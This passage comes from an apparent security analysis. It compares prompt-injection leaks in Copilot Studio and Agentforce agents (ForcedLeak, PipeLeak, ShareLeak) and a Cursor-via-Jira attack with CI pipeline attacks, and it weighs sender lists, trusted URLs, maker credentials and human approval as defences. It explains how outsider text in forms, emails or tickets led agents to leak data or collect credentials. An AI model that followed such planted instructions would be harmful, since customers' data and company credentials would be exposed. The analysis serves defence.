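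Claw Times says that Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. A week after the patch, Microsoft published a CVE record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). GitHub did not publish one for GitLost. Claw Times also says that the patch did not fully prevent data theft. That claim needs better support, because the same article calls the patch four months old when it was three months old by the article's own dates.

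In response to PipeLeak, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and turned on human confirmation by default for agents' email actions. The email change suggests that data could leave by email, which the list of trusted URLs doesn't control.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025, while ForcedLeak was still unrepaired, the company began requiring confirmation before an agent could cancel an order, reset a password or update a customer's contact details, among other changes. Those confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which only read data and sent it out. Confirmation also doesn't help if the attacker is the person confirming, which can happen when an agent talks directly to customers.

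### Which of the five classes apply

In every case, a model reads an outsider's text alongside the owner's instructions, as it did with the issue title, but here the text comes from a form field or an email. The text and the instructions can even arrive in a single message. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, a trigger sends the agent a message describing the event, and the person who builds the agent can add instructions to that message. For a new database row, the default message tells the agent to use the row's content.

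As in the CI attacks, these agents also had excess authority. Zenity's agent could email anyone, and the Agentforce agent could collect data unrelated to the lead.

The class of failed checks fits these agents less well. Zenity's agent had no check on senders, and Zenity Labs recommends listing the exact addresses that may start an agent. That could work for invoices from known suppliers, but not for an inbox meant for new customers, whose addresses aren't known in advance. In ForcedLeak, a check on who started the agent would have passed, because the employee was entitled to use it. The same problem arises when a maintainer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported.

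ForcedLeak is a clear case of one run influencing another, although no cache was involved. A visitor without an account saved text in a database, and an agent with far more access read it later. The old CI remedies don't work well here. GitHub could make caches read-only for untrusted triggers because a project can fill its cache in another way, but a lead form has to save what visitors write. A company can check that a phone number contains only digits, but it has no comparable test for a free-text description, which is also the part the employee wants the agent to read.

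Neither the email agent nor the agent in ForcedLeak fetched or ran an outsider's code. Microsoft says a Copilot Studio agent can choose only from actions and topics that its author defined. This limit removes the dangers of checking out a fork, but a small set of permitted actions was still enough to leak the records.

Emails and support tickets can also reach agents used for software development. SecurityWeek describes another Zenity demonstration, in which the coding assistant Cursor read a malicious Jira ticket and followed its instructions to collect credentials. Zenity found hundreds of company email systems that automatically open a Jira ticket for each message. A stranger without a Jira account could therefore send an email that becomes a ticket and is read by an agent on a developer's machine. This automatic step resembles an unprivileged workflow passing an artifact to a privileged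 one, except that the ticket may look like internal work by the time the agent reads it.

### Credentials that belong to the agent's maker

Copilot Studio's event triggers have no close equivalent of GitHub's temporary job token. According to Microsoft's documentation, the triggers can use only the credentials of the agent's maker. An agent that runs unattended must also use those credentials for every action that requires a login. Microsoft warns that this may let other people access data with the maker's permissions.

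Microsoft's list of misconfigurations includes this arrangement too. By default, tools in Copilot Studio use the credentials of the person using the agent, and Microsoft advises against using the maker's in production. If the documentation is up to date, though, a maker who wants an agent to answer email unattended can't follow that advice, because triggers can't run with an end user's credentials. But Ferreira's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a Microsoft notice about an option to do this. Even with that option, the agent would use the credentials of an employee who had enabled it, because a customer who sends an email has no account for it to use.

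The closest equivalent to a restricted job token is probably a separate account that can read only the records the agent needs. The maker would use this account to authorise the agent's connections. The account would still last longer than a job token. Microsoft warns that agents may keep running after their owners have left the company, with nobody responsible for checking what the agents can access.

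### Other controls and their CI equivalents

| CI control | Nearest equivalent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Check for write access | List of permitted senders | Excludes new customers |
| Workflow file that others can review | Warnings before publication, an inventory of agents and an activity log | A maker can ignore the warnings, and the log records what has already happened |
| Organisation-wide rules on triggers | Administrators can block event triggers | Also stops useful agents |
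| Egress firewall | Trusted URLs | Doesn't cover email |
| Staged write | Human approval of an action | Takes time, and people may stop reading closely |

The lack of a workflow file may matter most. A maintainer can require a colleague to approve any change to a workflow file, and a scanner can check the file in seconds. But Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* acknowledges that people without technical training can build and deploy agents with no central security review. Companies can restore some of that review by using Microsoft's deployment pipelines, which offer approval steps.

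Microsoft's security product, Defender, can also inspect each tool call before it runs. Microsoft (2026) illustrates this with a finance agent that automatically processes every message sent to an invoice address. Like a staged write, the inspection happens after the agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. However, Defender has to judge whether the request is suspicious, while a fixed limit on recipients works without judging the attacker's wording.

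These controls don't cover third-party tools that change after a company approves them. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance team reviews a third-party tool for checking suppliers' bank details, and an attacker later uses the tool's description to mislead the agent. This is a dependency problem, as with tj-actions, because the attack doesn't depend on who started the agent.

### Where the comparison with CI is weak

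Security companies demonstrated the leaks described here, whereas the CI cases include real attacks with known victims. Zenity also gives no success rate for its emails. Its 2025 results show that this design could leak data, but they are weak evidence of how often a current model would follow such instructions.

There is also no good estimate of how many companies are exposed. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar attacks, while SecurityWeek puts the number of internet-facing Copilot Studio agents at more than 3,000. A reachable agent may not be exploitable, since it may have no sensitive data or no way to send that data out. Wang and colleagues could check such details for CI because they had the workflow files, but outsiders can't read the configuration of a company's private agent.

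Fixes are easier to deploy to these agents than to CI workflows, because Microsoft and Salesforce run the platforms and can change a default for every customer at once. When GitHub corrected its templates, the copies already in other people's repositories stayed the same. The damage from a leak may be harder to undo, though, because a company can't revoke its customers' names, addresses and past requests the way a project can revoke a stolen publishing token.
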